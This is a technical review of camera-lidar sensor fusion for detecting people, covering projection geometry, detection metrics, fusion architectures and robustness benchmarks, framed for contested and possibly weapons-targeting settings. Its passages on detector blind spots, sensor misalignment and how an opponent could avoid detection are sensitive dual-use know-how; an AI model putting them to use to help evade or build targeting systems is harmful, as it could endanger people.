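# Camera and lidar fusion for recognising people and objects in contested environments: how it fails and how reliable it can be shown to be

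## What cameras and lidar measure, and what a detector reports

Camera-lidar fusion combines images with laser distance measurements so that a machine can find the people and objects around it, classify them and locate them in three dimensions. A lidar emits laser pulses and computes distance from the time each reflection takes to return. Sensor fusion means combining several kinds of data, called modalities, into one estimate. Self-driving cars made the pairing of camera and lidar common. Ground robots and drones also carry it, and it can be used to find targets for a weapon.

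A camera records colour, texture and edges in fine detail but does not measure distance. A lidar measures distance to within centimetres, but only at scattered points, and it records little about appearance. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, argued from this that no single type of sensor is enough, and cited work suggesting that combining types also gives redundancy against sabotage, failure and bad weather. Whether that redundancy is real matters where an error can kill.

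### One person, 30 metres away

The cars that recorded nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, are a convenient example because their sensor specifications are published. Suppose a person 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide stands in daylight 30 m in front of one of these cars.

Light reflects off the person's clothes, passes through a lens and falls on a grid of light-sensitive cells. The front camera has a 70-degree field of view and produces an image 1,600 pixels wide, so the person fills a patch about 67 pixels tall and 19 wide. That patch has more than 1,200 pixels, enough to show a coat or a bag, but the image does not record distance. A child 1.40 m tall at 24 m fills a patch of the same height, and software that works from a single image has to infer which it is from indirect cues, such as where the feet meet the ground.

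The lidar supplies its own light. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a typical design in which a laser diode emits near-infrared light, a steering mechanism sweeps the beam across the scene, and a photodetector turns the returning light into an electrical signal. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the travel time. A pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to reach the person and return, and measuring the distance to within 2 cm requires timing the pulse to within about 0.13 billionths of a second.

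The lidar is precise, but it measures few points. Its datasheet, *HDL-32E* (2018), gives 32 beams spaced 1.33 degrees apart vertically, and a horizontal spacing of 0.1 to 0.4 degrees depending on how fast the unit spins. The nuScenes cars spun it at its fastest rate, 20 turns a second, so the horizontal spacing was about 0.4 degrees. At 30 m, neighbouring beams are about 70 cm apart vertically and successive pulses about 21 cm apart horizontally. Two or three beams cross the person, each landing two or three pulses, so one full turn yields between four and nine points. All the positions measured in one scan form the point cloud. Each point also has an intensity, which is the strength of the reflection. *Visual Place Recognition using LiDAR Intensity Information* (2021) reports that intensity varies with the material, roughness and moisture of the surface and with the angle at which the beam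 strikes, so it is a poor substitute for a photograph.

Software can make the lidar point cloud denser by combining successive scans. The nuScenes rules allow half a second of past data, or ten scans, and when Caesar and colleagues gave a lidar detector ten scans instead of one, its main accuracy score rose from 21.9% to 28.8%. Combining scans also blurs moving objects. A moving pedestrian in the dataset covers 1.3 m a second on average, and so shifts by 65 cm in half a second.

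A detector, today nearly always a trained neural network, takes in the pixels, the points or both and outputs a list of detections, each with a class, a 3D box and a confidence score. For the person at 30 m, a good detection might have the class "pedestrian", a box centred 30.1 m ahead with its width, length, height and heading, and a score of 0.62. In nuScenes the detector must also estimate velocity and an attribute such as sitting or standing. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that ranks the detections. It is not necessarily the probability that a detection is correct, because detections scored 0.62 may be correct far more or less often than 62% of the time. Confidence calibration is a separate property that describes how closely the scores match how often detections are correct.

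A detector can report only the classes on its list. Human annotators sorted nuScenes objects into 23 classes, but the detection task uses ten and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". It leaves out wheelchairs and strollers. A perfect score on this task would be no evidence that a system can tell a police officer from any other adult.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

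To score a detector, a program compares its output with the annotated boxes. A miss is an object that the detector fails to report. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there or is of another class. Because nuScenes matches boxes class by class, a person labelled as a traffic cone counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm for a traffic cone.

The user sets a confidence threshold and ignores entries in the list that fall below it. The invented counts below show the effect of lowering the threshold in a scene with ten people. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real people found.

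| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 38% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 finds three more people but adds fourteen false alarms. The detector outputs nothing for the tenth person at any score, so no threshold would find them.

Which row is best depends on what the machine does with its detections. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats recall as more important for pedestrians and cyclists, because braking for nothing does less harm than failing to brake. This reasoning holds for a car but does not automatically apply to a machine that fires on what it detects, because a false alarm may then kill someone.

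### What mAP and NDS measure, and what they hide

Researchers usually compare detectors over a range of thresholds rather than at a single one. They lower the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision (AP) for one class. In nuScenes, a detection counts as a hit if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and the benchmark computes AP for each class at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the forty resulting values, four for each of the ten classes.

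Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance over the older measure, the overlap between the two boxes, because people are small. If a detector places a half-metre-wide box 60 cm to one side of a pedestrian, it has clearly found someone, but its box does not overlap the true one.

Averaging over classes gives each class a tenth of the weight, so a detector that never found a person but detected every other class perfectly would score 90%. Detectors that make different errors can also get the same score. Take a test with ten people and ten vehicles. When there are no false alarms, AP for each class is the share of its objects found (ignoring a small trim that nuScenes applies to the curve). A detector that misses five people and one vehicle would therefore score 70%, as would one that misses one person and five vehicles. A third detector that finds all twenty objects would also score 70% if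 three in ten of its reports were false at every level of confidence, so it would report eight or nine objects that do not exist.

It happens with real detectors too. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, which uses only lidar, with MonoDIS, which uses only camera images:

| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| AP, cars | 68.4% | 47.8% |
| AP, pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
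| AP, traffic cones | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| AP, bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| Average position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Average velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

The two detectors have the same mAP, but one misses nearly all bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser pulses, and the other is much worse at finding people.

The last row is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which the dataset's makers designed to take in more than hits and misses. Half of it is mAP. The other half comes from five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attribute, measured on the objects that the detector did find:

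NDS = [5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] ÷ 10

Any error above 1 counts as 1. For MonoDIS, the first term is 1.52 and the five credits are 0.26, 0.74, 0.45, 0 and 0.87, which gives 3.84 ÷ 10, or 38.4%. The velocity credit is 0 because the error, 1.55 m/s, exceeds the cap. An error of 10 m/s would also give 0.

Unlike mAP, NDS distinguishes the two detectors, but it is still an average and ignores the direction of an error. A box placed a metre too far away gets the same position error as one placed a metre too close, though only the first could make a car brake late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report how closely such scores track the collision rate of a simulated vehicle. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for a variant of NDS that rewards boxes for covering the side of the object that faces the vehicle.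 Squaring the mAP figure suggests that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collisions. A relationship of that strength is useful for ranking designs but is weak evidence of safety, and the simulation covered only driving.

### What each sensor finds on the nuScenes streets

Much of the evidence on fusion comes from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours in total. Two small electric cars, each carrying six cameras, one 32-beam lidar and five radars, recorded the scenes in Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew 1.4 million boxes around objects in frames taken twice a second. About a fifth of the frames come from scenes marked as rainy, and 11.6% come from night scenes.

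Camera and lidar detectors often find different objects in the same scene. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over the same nuScenes scenes with a threshold of 0.3. The two detectors both found 28.4% of pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7%, only the lidar detector found 20.8%, and neither found the remaining 37.1%. Counting all objects, not just pedestrians, both detectors missed 5.2% within 10 m and 58.3% beyond 50 m.

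Fusion can help because more than a third of pedestrians were detected in only one modality. But 37% were missed by both detectors, which is a reason for caution, since only about 29% would have been if the two had failed independently. The same people tend to be hard for both to detect, as expected when the cause is distance or a parked van.

The pattern in these figures is more trustworthy than their exact values. Cao and colleagues counted a hit only if the boxes overlapped by at least 30% of their combined area. For a box half a metre wide, that rules out a sideways error of more than about 27 cm, so some of the "missed" pedestrians were probably detected but misplaced. The figures also depend on the software. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. The gap in mAP between the sensors varies too. Cao and colleagues' detectors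 scored 55.0% for camera and 65.5% for lidar, while Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, measured 35.6% for camera, 64.7% for lidar and 68.5% for both together.

The official nuScenes score also leaves out some of the hardest objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that the evaluation excludes annotated objects with no lidar or radar return, and counts roughly 122,000 objects within scoring range in the validation scenes. Cao and colleagues, who did not apply this filter, counted 187,544. Objects more than 50 m away are never scored, and Hays, Ramanan and Kong (2022) found that almost half of them contained no lidar points. If a person produces no lidar or radar return, failing to detect them does not count as a miss. Excluding objects without returns is reasonable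 for comparing detectors on a road, but it removes the cases that someone hiding from a lidar would try to create.

The data are also cleaner than a working vehicle's in other ways. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team checked the alignment of camera and lidar for every recording and discarded scenes in which the timing did not match. Training and test scenes come from the same districts, and the paper cites a finding that more than 80% of validation and test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. The makers defend this overlap for a robotaxi that works in a mapped area. A machine sent somewhere new faces distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use differ from those in which its model was tested, and the test gives little evidence of how well the model would perform there.

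### Nature, faults and opponents

A contested environment is one in which an opponent tries to hide, deceive, jam or destroy. People often use "contested" loosely to mean any harsh place, a habit King (2024) criticises in *Contested Logistics Environment Defined*. Writing about army supply, he argues that bad weather, mountains and poor roads hamper every operation, and that an environment becomes contested only when an adversary acts on purpose. He concedes that intent is hard to prove. The distinction also applies well to sensors, which can fail for three different reasons.

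Natural conditions, faults and opponents can all cause a detector to fail. Fog scatters the laser light, darkness leaves the camera with too little light, and a wall blocks both sensors. Such conditions occur with some frequency regardless of how well a detector handles them, and a tester can go out and sample them. Faults, such as a dead camera, a late data packet or a shifted mounting bracket, have causes that engineers can trace and rates that they can try to estimate. An opponent, however, can choose conditions that exploit the detector's weaknesses. Someone who learns that a system misses people in a certain posture or covering can produce that case every time, and an error rate averaged over ordinary streets then predicts very little.

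Different causes of error can be hard to tell apart using only the machine's own data. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Their lowest grade of intensity includes attacks whose effects nobody could distinguish from harmless faults. They also stress that an attack on one sensor matters only if the error persists through fusion and the later stages and changes what the vehicle does.

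Public evidence on all three comes mostly from road driving. Fong and colleagues list 29 datasets that combine cameras with lidar, all of them about driving. Because driving is the subject of their survey, the list does not prove that military equivalents are missing, but few measurements from weapons have been published. The geometry of pixels and pulses is the same on a battlefield as on a road, but the hit rates differ because the road figures depend on pedestrians being upright and in city clothes, on the streets where the detector was trained, and on nobody trying to defeat it.

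## How camera and lidar data are combined

To combine a point cloud with an image, software has to match laser points to the pixels that show the same place. This matching depends on calibration, which measures the sensors' position and orientation relative to each other.

### From a laser return to a pixel

The software first converts a point from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's:

P_camera = R · P_lidar + t

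R is a rotation that accounts for the different directions in which the two sensors face, and t is the shift from one mounting position to the other. The result has three parts: X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it. A projection then gives the column u and the row v of the matching pixel:

u = f · X / Z + c_x

v = f · Y / Z + c_y

Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (c_x, c_y) is the pixel straight ahead of the camera, near the middle of the image.

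Suppose the lidar faces the same way as the camera and sits 1 m behind it. It measures a return 51 m ahead and 2 m to the right, so in camera coordinates X is 2 and Z is 50. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the point lands 1,000 × 2 / 50 = 40 pixels to the right of the centre. In an image 1,600 pixels wide, that is column 840.

The calculation cannot be reversed, because dividing by Z discards the distance. A pixel therefore corresponds to a ray of possible positions. Column 840, for example, also fits a point 1 m to the side at 25 m, or 4 m to the side at 100 m. Much of the difference between fusion designs is in how they handle this ambiguity.

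A moving vehicle needs a further correction because its sensors do not record at the same instant. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps used for nuScenes. They convert lidar points from the lidar's coordinates to the vehicle's, then from the vehicle's position at the time of the laser scan to its position at the time of the photograph, and finally to the camera's coordinates. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 cm in the 50 milliseconds its lidar takes for one turn. These steps correct for the car's own motion but not for anyone else's.

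### Merging at the start or at the end

*CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) sorts fusion designs by the stage at which they merge the data. Early fusion combines the camera and lidar data at the input. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and combines the outputs. Deep fusion, also called intermediate fusion, combines features, the lists of numbers a network uses to describe small patches of an image or of space. Other researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently, but in any scheme the stage of merging determines which errors the software can still correct.

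PointPainting is an early design. A network first gives every pixel in the image a score for each class. The software then projects each lidar point into the image and attaches to it the scores of the pixel it lands on. In nuScenes a point starts with five numbers (three coordinates, an intensity and a time) and ends with sixteen, because the network scores ten classes plus background. A lidar detector then takes these "painted" points as input.

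The scores supply information that point clouds lack. Vora and colleagues show a pedestrian and a pole, both 25 m from the car, whose laser points look almost alike. Painting raised the mAP of an improved PointPillars on the nuScenes test set from 40.1% to 46.4%. AP rose by 16.8 points for traffic cones, 10.1 for bicycles and 9.3 for pedestrians, but only 1.9 for cars, which return plenty of pulses.

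However, image information enters only through lidar points. If no pulses return from a person, there is nothing to paint, however clear the image. Under 5% of camera features match a point from a 32-beam lidar, according to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), and the software drops the rest. If the image network mistakes a person for background, the lidar detector receives the wrong scores along with the person's points and has no image to check them against. A person's points can get the wrong scores even with perfect calibration, because a lidar on the roof may measure someone over the top of a parked car while the camera, mounted lower, records only the car at that pixel.

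CLOCs combines the data late, after an image detector has drawn 2D boxes and a lidar detector has drawn 3D boxes. Both detectors use very low thresholds, so they output many doubtful candidates. The software projects each 3D box into the image and pairs it with every 2D box of the same class that it overlaps. For each pair, a small network computes a new score for the 3D box from four numbers: the degree of overlap, the two confidence scores and the distance of the 3D box from the lidar. If a 3D box belongs to several pairs, it gets the highest of their scores. CLOCs keeps unmatched 3D boxes as candidates, with −1 in place of the missing image values, because a lidar sometimes picks up objects that the image detector misses.

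A weak lidar candidate can thus rise above the threshold if it coincides with a strong image candidate. Pang and colleagues tested this on cars in KITTI, an older driving dataset. At medium difficulty, average precision rose from 72.6% to 78.5% with the lidar detector SECOND, but only from 80.3% to 80.7% with the stronger PV-RCNN.

Late fusion keeps image errors out of the lidar detector's boxes, but it can change only the scores of those boxes. Pang and colleagues write that late fusion "prunes rather than creates" detections. If the lidar detector proposes no box for a person, late fusion drops the image candidate because it has no lidar box to match. If the lidar detector places the box a metre off, the final box is also a metre off. Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal (2026), in *CLOCs-R*, plan to add radar to the method but will still take all the boxes from the lidar detector.

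Checking lidar detections against the camera image can also raise mean average precision (mAP) while causing some people to be missed. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* tests a rule that needs no training. It leaves a lidar box's confidence score unchanged if the image confirms the box, multiplies it by 0.85 if the image contradicts the box, and multiplies it by 0.60 if nothing detected in the image corresponds to the box. The rule raised the mAP of CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, from 59.6% to 63.0%, about half the gain of a trained fusion method. But if only the lidar detects a person, a score of 0.45 falls to 0.27, and a user with a threshold of 0.3 will not see the detection.

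### BEVFusion, step by step

Most recent designs merge camera and lidar data at an intermediate stage. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes the current mainstream as fusion in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid of the ground around the vehicle. Liu and colleagues chose BEV because the alternatives lose information. Painting drops most of the image, and projecting the lidar points into the image puts a person's outline next to a wall that may be 20 m behind them.

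BEVFusion first shrinks each of the six camera images to 256 × 704 pixels. A network then reduces each image to a grid of 32 × 88 cells, with one feature g per cell. A person 30 m away is roughly four cells tall and one wide.

The network then estimates the distance to whatever each cell contains. For each cell, it outputs probabilities p_d, which sum to 1, for 118 distances d spaced half a metre apart from 1 m to 59.5 m. Since a child at 24 m can fill the same patch of the image as an adult at 30 m, the network might give 30 m a probability of 0.5 and 24 m a probability of 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other distances.

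*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) introduced the next step, known as lifting. The software places a copy of the feature at every distance along the cell's ray and scales each copy by its probability:

g_d = p_d · g

It finds the position of each copy by solving the projection formula for X and Y with the assumed distance in place of Z:

X = (u − c_x) · d / f

Y = (v − c_y) · d / f

In the example, the copy at 30 m has half of the feature's strength and the copy at 24 m has three-tenths. With six images of 32 × 88 cells each and 118 distances per cell, each frame produces about two million copies.

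Pooling collapses the copies into the top-down grid, whose cells are, for instance, 40 cm wide. Each grid cell receives the sum of all the copies above it, at any height:

F_camera(x, y) = sum of all g_d that fall in cell (x, y)

This was once the slowest part of the process. Liu and colleagues cut the time for the whole camera-to-grid conversion from more than 500 milliseconds to 12, partly by calculating in advance which cell each copy belongs to. These stored assignments are correct only while the calibration remains valid.

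The lidar branch is simpler because lidar measures distance directly. The software sorts the points into voxels, small boxes 7.5 cm wide. A 3D network computes features from the voxels and flattens those features along the vertical axis into a matching grid, F_lidar(x, y).

The two grids now line up, and the software joins them by concatenation, which means that it puts the camera's and the lidar's numbers for each cell end to end in one longer list:

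F_fused = E([F_camera ; F_lidar])

E is a set of convolutional layers, which combine each cell with its neighbours. They are included partly because a wrong distance estimate can place a camera feature slightly away from the lidar feature of the same object.

Finally, the detection head computes a map for each class, with peaks at likely object centres. At each peak it estimates the object's size, heading and velocity, and it uses the peak's height as the confidence score. The whole process takes 119 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card.

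Because camera features reach grid cells that no laser pulse reached, BEVFusion can in principle report a person who has no lidar points, which PointPainting and CLOCs cannot do. However, once E has mixed the grids, no camera-only or lidar-only detection remains to compare with the output. A bad distance estimate puts a person's image features in the wrong cell, where they can weaken a true detection or support a false one. One reason such errors are common, according to *DeGuNet* (2026), is that image networks usually start from training on flat images, which does not directly teach them to order things by distance in metres.

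The grid blurs detail. *GaussianFusion* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for BEVFusion with different cell sizes. Cells 1 m wide, in which two people can stand side by side, gave an NDS of 70.5%. Cells 25 cm wide gave 72.7%, but memory use rose from 3.2 to 20.6 gigabytes. The paper's own design represents the scene with soft-edged 3D blobs and converts them to a grid only after merging the sensor data. With half-metre cells, it scored 74.0%, against 71.4% for BEVFusion.

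### Designs that start from objects

Other intermediate designs work through a list of possible objects instead of a grid of places. Each entry, or object query, is a list of numbers q with a position. The network updates a query by attention, which compares it with the features of the image or the point cloud and then takes a weighted average of them:

w_n = softmax(q · k_n / √D)

update = sum of w_n · v_n over all features n

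The network computes k_n and v_n, both of length D, from feature n. The softmax function produces positive weights that sum to 1. After one or more rounds, a small network converts each query into a class, a box and a score.

*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) takes its queries from the lidar alone. The network computes a map of likely object centres from the lidar features, turns the highest peaks into queries and estimates a first set of boxes. Each query then draws on the image, giving less weight to pixels farther from where its box projects. Because each query can draw on a range of nearby pixels, the method depends less than PointPainting on matching each lidar point to exactly the right pixel. However, the image is used only after the queries are set, so a person without a peak in the lidar map gets no box. To address this, Bai and colleagues offer an optional module that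 adds image features to the map.

In *Cross Modal Transformer* (CMT), Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) let every query attend to both sensors from the beginning. The queries start at positions spread through the space around the vehicle. Each image feature carries a code for a series of points along its ray, so CMT never settles on one distance for a pixel. Each lidar feature carries a code for its place on the ground. Attention matches queries to features partly through both kinds of code. Yan and colleagues also withheld the camera or the lidar at random during training, so that the detector would keep working if either was missing. This training raised mAP from 69.1% to 70.3% even with both sensors present.

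*SparseFusion* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) runs a camera branch and a lidar branch in parallel, each with its own queries and boxes. It converts the camera branch's candidates to lidar coordinates and merges the two sets using attention. This resembles late fusion, except that the branches pass on features as well as boxes, and an object found only by the camera branch can remain after the merge.

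Before these branches begin, SparseFusion adds lidar distances to the image features and image features to the lidar grid. Xie and colleagues had good reason to do this, because a lidar detector can confuse a standing person with a tree trunk, and an image detector judges distance poorly. But the exchange also lets an error in either sensor affect both branches. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates the separation when it describes the branches as basically independent of each other.

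### Scores on clean data

Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, compare published detectors on the nuScenes validation set, 150 scenes of ordinary driving to which nobody has added faults or bad weather. These are some of their figures:

| Detector | Sensors | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | camera | 34.3% | 41.5% |
| PETR | camera | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.6% | 66.8% |
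| TransFusion-L | lidar | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| TransFusion | both | 67.5% | 71.3% |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5% | 71.4% |
| CMT | both | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| SparseFusion | both | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| SARFusion | both | 71.1% | 73.7% |

Their own design, SARFusion, selects a camera, lidar or fused branch for each query. Other detectors have scored higher. Cao and colleagues measured 72.1% mAP for the fused detector GAFusion, and GaussianFusion reached an NDS of 74.4% with its finest grid. The camera rows are also out of date, since the camera detector in Cao and colleagues' comparison scored 55.0%.

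Differences of less than one percentage point between fused designs mean little. When Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the published models themselves, they got 66.7% for TransFusion and 71.0% for SparseFusion, which puts SparseFusion level with SARFusion.

Comparing a new fused detector with an old lidar detector exaggerates the benefit of fusion, because training and tuning have improved as well. PointPillars, which uses no camera, scored 30.5% in its original nuScenes test and 40.1% in the improved version that Vora and colleagues painted. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, on the validation set, it scored 52.3%. That increase is larger than any fusion gain on record here. A fairer test runs the same design with one sensor and with both:

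| Design | Reported by | Camera | Lidar | Both | Gain from adding the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, short training | Liu and colleagues | 33.3% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 8.8 points |
| CMT | Yan and colleagues | 40.6% | 62.4% | 70.3% | 7.9 points |
| BEVFusion, full training | Kumar and colleagues | 35.6% | 64.7% | 68.5% | 3.8 points |
| TransFusion | Yan and colleagues | cannot run | 65.1% | 67.5% | 2.4 points |

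Adding a camera to a lidar raises mAP by 2 to 9 points, while adding a lidar to a camera raises it by 30 or more. The better the lidar detector is on its own, the less the camera adds. CLOCs showed the same pattern on KITTI. Four rows are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that part of the gain in some papers comes from a weak baseline.

### What the camera adds, and why position comes from the lidar

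The camera mainly helps the detector recognise objects, rather than locate them. When Yan and colleagues added it to the lidar version of CMT, mAP on the nuScenes test set rose from 65.3% to 72.0%, but the average position error fell only from 28.6 to 27.9 cm. With the camera alone the error was 61.6 cm, and this understates the camera's weakness because the average includes only detections matched to real objects.

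The projection formula explains the difference. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel at 50 m corresponds to 5 cm sideways, so a camera measures direction very well. It measures distance much less accurately. A person 1.75 m tall fills 35 pixels at 50 m. If the software infers distance from height and draws the box one pixel too tall, it gets 48.6 m, an error of 1.4 m. If the person is 10% shorter than the software assumes, the error is more than 5 m. Real networks do better by using other cues, but a lidar measures distance directly by timing a pulse.

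How much a fused system relies on lidar also depends on its design. CLOCs takes every box from the lidar detector, and TransFusion takes its starting points from the lidar. A good score with both sensors is therefore weak evidence that the same system could locate a person using the camera alone.

The camera contributes most for small objects. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks. The results on distance seem to conflict. The share of objects that only the camera detector found peaked at 11.3% between 10 and 30 m and fell to 3.8% beyond 50 m. Yet Liu and colleagues report that fusion improved their lidar detector most for distant objects, and Beuck and colleagues note that gains from CLOCs were largest at 40 to 50 m.

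Both can be true, because it is harder for a camera to find an object alone than to help lidar find it. At 60 m, a camera detector seldom places a box accurately enough to satisfy Cao and colleagues' overlap rule. But the same image can still show that a few laser points belong to a person, and those points then give the person's position. This requires at least a few lidar returns from the person.

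### Linking detections into tracks

A detector locates objects at one moment, even if it uses a few past scans. A tracker links these detections over time, so the machine can treat a series of boxes as one person walking. For each object it keeps a track, which holds at least a position and a velocity. When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts where each object should be and matches the predictions to the new detections, usually by distance or overlap. It then corrects the matched tracks, opens new tracks for the leftover detections, and deletes tracks that have gone several frames without a match.

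If the next frame comes half a second later, the tracker predicts that a walking pedestrian will be about 65 cm further on and assigns them the detection nearest to that spot. Errors in the estimated velocity shift this prediction. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the average velocity error with the camera alone was 0.90 m/s, which adds up to 45 cm over half a second, enough for the tracker to swap two people walking shoulder to shoulder. With the lidar alone the error was 0.24 m/s, or 12 cm over the same interval. Adding the camera to the lidar did not reduce the error, which was 0.26 m/s with both sensors.

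Tracking works better when the detections are good. Bai and colleagues extended TransFusion to tracking and took first place on the nuScenes tracking leaderboard of the time. Tracking can also bridge short gaps in detection. If a detector missed a person in one frame out of five, and each miss were independent of the last, the chance of missing them in any three consecutive frames would be less than 1%. Real misses are rarely independent, because their cause often persists from one frame to the next. A tracker cannot open a track for someone the detector never reports. Waiting for several matches before acting doesn't remove every false alarm either, because a signpost that the detector labels as a person in every frame produces a long, steady track.

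## Misaligned, late and missing sensor data

A fused detector matches laser points to pixels using an earlier calibration and timestamps from the sensors' clocks. If a sensor has moved since the calibration, or a clock is wrong, the points land on the wrong pixels, and the detector's output may not show the error. Sensors can also stop working.

### How far a point moves

Suppose a knock turns the lidar by 1° relative to the camera, and the software keeps using the old rotation. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point near the centre of the image shifts by

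1,000 × tan(1°) ≈ 17 pixels

and at a distance of 50 m this corresponds to

50 m × tan(1°) ≈ 0.87 m

A person half a metre wide fills only 10 pixels at 50 m, so the misalignment puts all of their laser points on the background. At 10 m the same person is 50 pixels wide, and about two-thirds of the points still land on them. PointPainting would give the distant person's points the scores of whatever is beside that person in the image. BEVFusion would place the distant person's image features about two grid cells away from their lidar features.

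Sliding a sensor sideways matters much less at long range. A 2 cm slide shifts a point by 4 pixels at 5 m but by less than half a pixel at 50 m.

Ordinary driving can rotate sensors enough to matter. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) attribute this to vibration on bumpy roads and warn that the errors can accumulate with mileage. *MambaFusion* (2026) also lists thermal expansion and stress in the mountings as causes, and treats a drift of 0.5° as realistic in the field. That drift amounts to 44 cm at 50 m, nearly the width of a person. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) report that the team that recorded ONCE, another driving dataset, had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day. All this evidence comes from road vehicles.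 Recoil or a nearby explosion would presumably shift a mounting faster, but these papers did not measure either.

Delays between the sensors also shift lidar points in the image. A car that crosses the view at 10 m/s travels 1 m in 100 milliseconds, which at 50 m is 20 pixels. A walking pedestrian moves only 13 cm in that time. Turning can matter more than either, because a vehicle carrying the sensors that turns at 20° a second shifts the whole scene by 2° in 100 milliseconds. Software can correct for this turn only if it has the time at which each sensor recorded its data, and if a clock is wrong, the correction itself misaligns the data.

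Some misalignment remains even when the sensors' clocks are correct, because a spinning lidar measures each object at a different moment of its turn. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset from real roads, matching scans to images by timestamp alone left objects an average of 62 pixels out of place. Matching each object by its own measurement time reduced the offset to 50 pixels, so timing accounted for only part of the error.

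### MultiCorrupt: ten faults, five detectors

Researchers estimate the effect on detectors with corruption benchmarks, which degrade recorded sensor data in controlled ways and measure the loss of accuracy. MultiCorrupt (2024) is by now a historical baseline, though Zhao and colleagues still list misalignment, missing cameras and lost lidar beams among the conditions that can severely degrade detectors. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied ten corruptions to nuScenes, each at three severities, and ran five detectors from 2022 and 2023 on the results. Their measure, resistance ability (RA), is the share of its clean score that a detector keeps under corruption c at severity s:

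RA(c, s) = NDS(c, s) ÷ NDS(clean)

RA is averaged over the three severities of each corruption, then over the ten corruptions. BEVFusion, for example, has a clean NDS of 71.4% and keeps 70.5% of it when the sensors are misaligned, for an average NDS of 50.4%.

| Corruption, from mild to severe | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 8 or 4 lidar beams left out of 32 | 78.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
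| 70%, 80% or 90% of lidar points removed | 92.5% | 87.9% | 87.2% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Camera frames dropped, probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 97.4% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 84.2% |
| Frozen frames, probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 78.8% | 77.7% | 74.2% | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Misalignment of 1°, 2° or 3°, probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 80.9% | 71.4% | 70.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| Motion blur and jitter | 84.1% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
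| Darkness | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Overexposure | 93.7% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| Fog, visibility 300, 150 or 50 m | 80.6% | 76.7% | 75.2% | 75.4% | 58.3% |
| Snow, 5, 35 or 70 mm an hour | 83.3% | 77.0% | 77.4% | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| Mean | 86.5% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 79.5% |

CMT held up best overall, although it came last under overexposure. Its lead comes mainly from its results under lidar loss, misalignment, fog and snow. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute its robustness to keeping camera and lidar features separate, so that damage to one set leaves the other intact, and to training with one sensor missing. They add that more study is needed to tell whether such training would help other designs. CMT also uses much larger images than BEVFusion (1,600 × 640 pixels against 704 × 256), so the benchmark results are not enough to tell which of these differences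 produced the lead.

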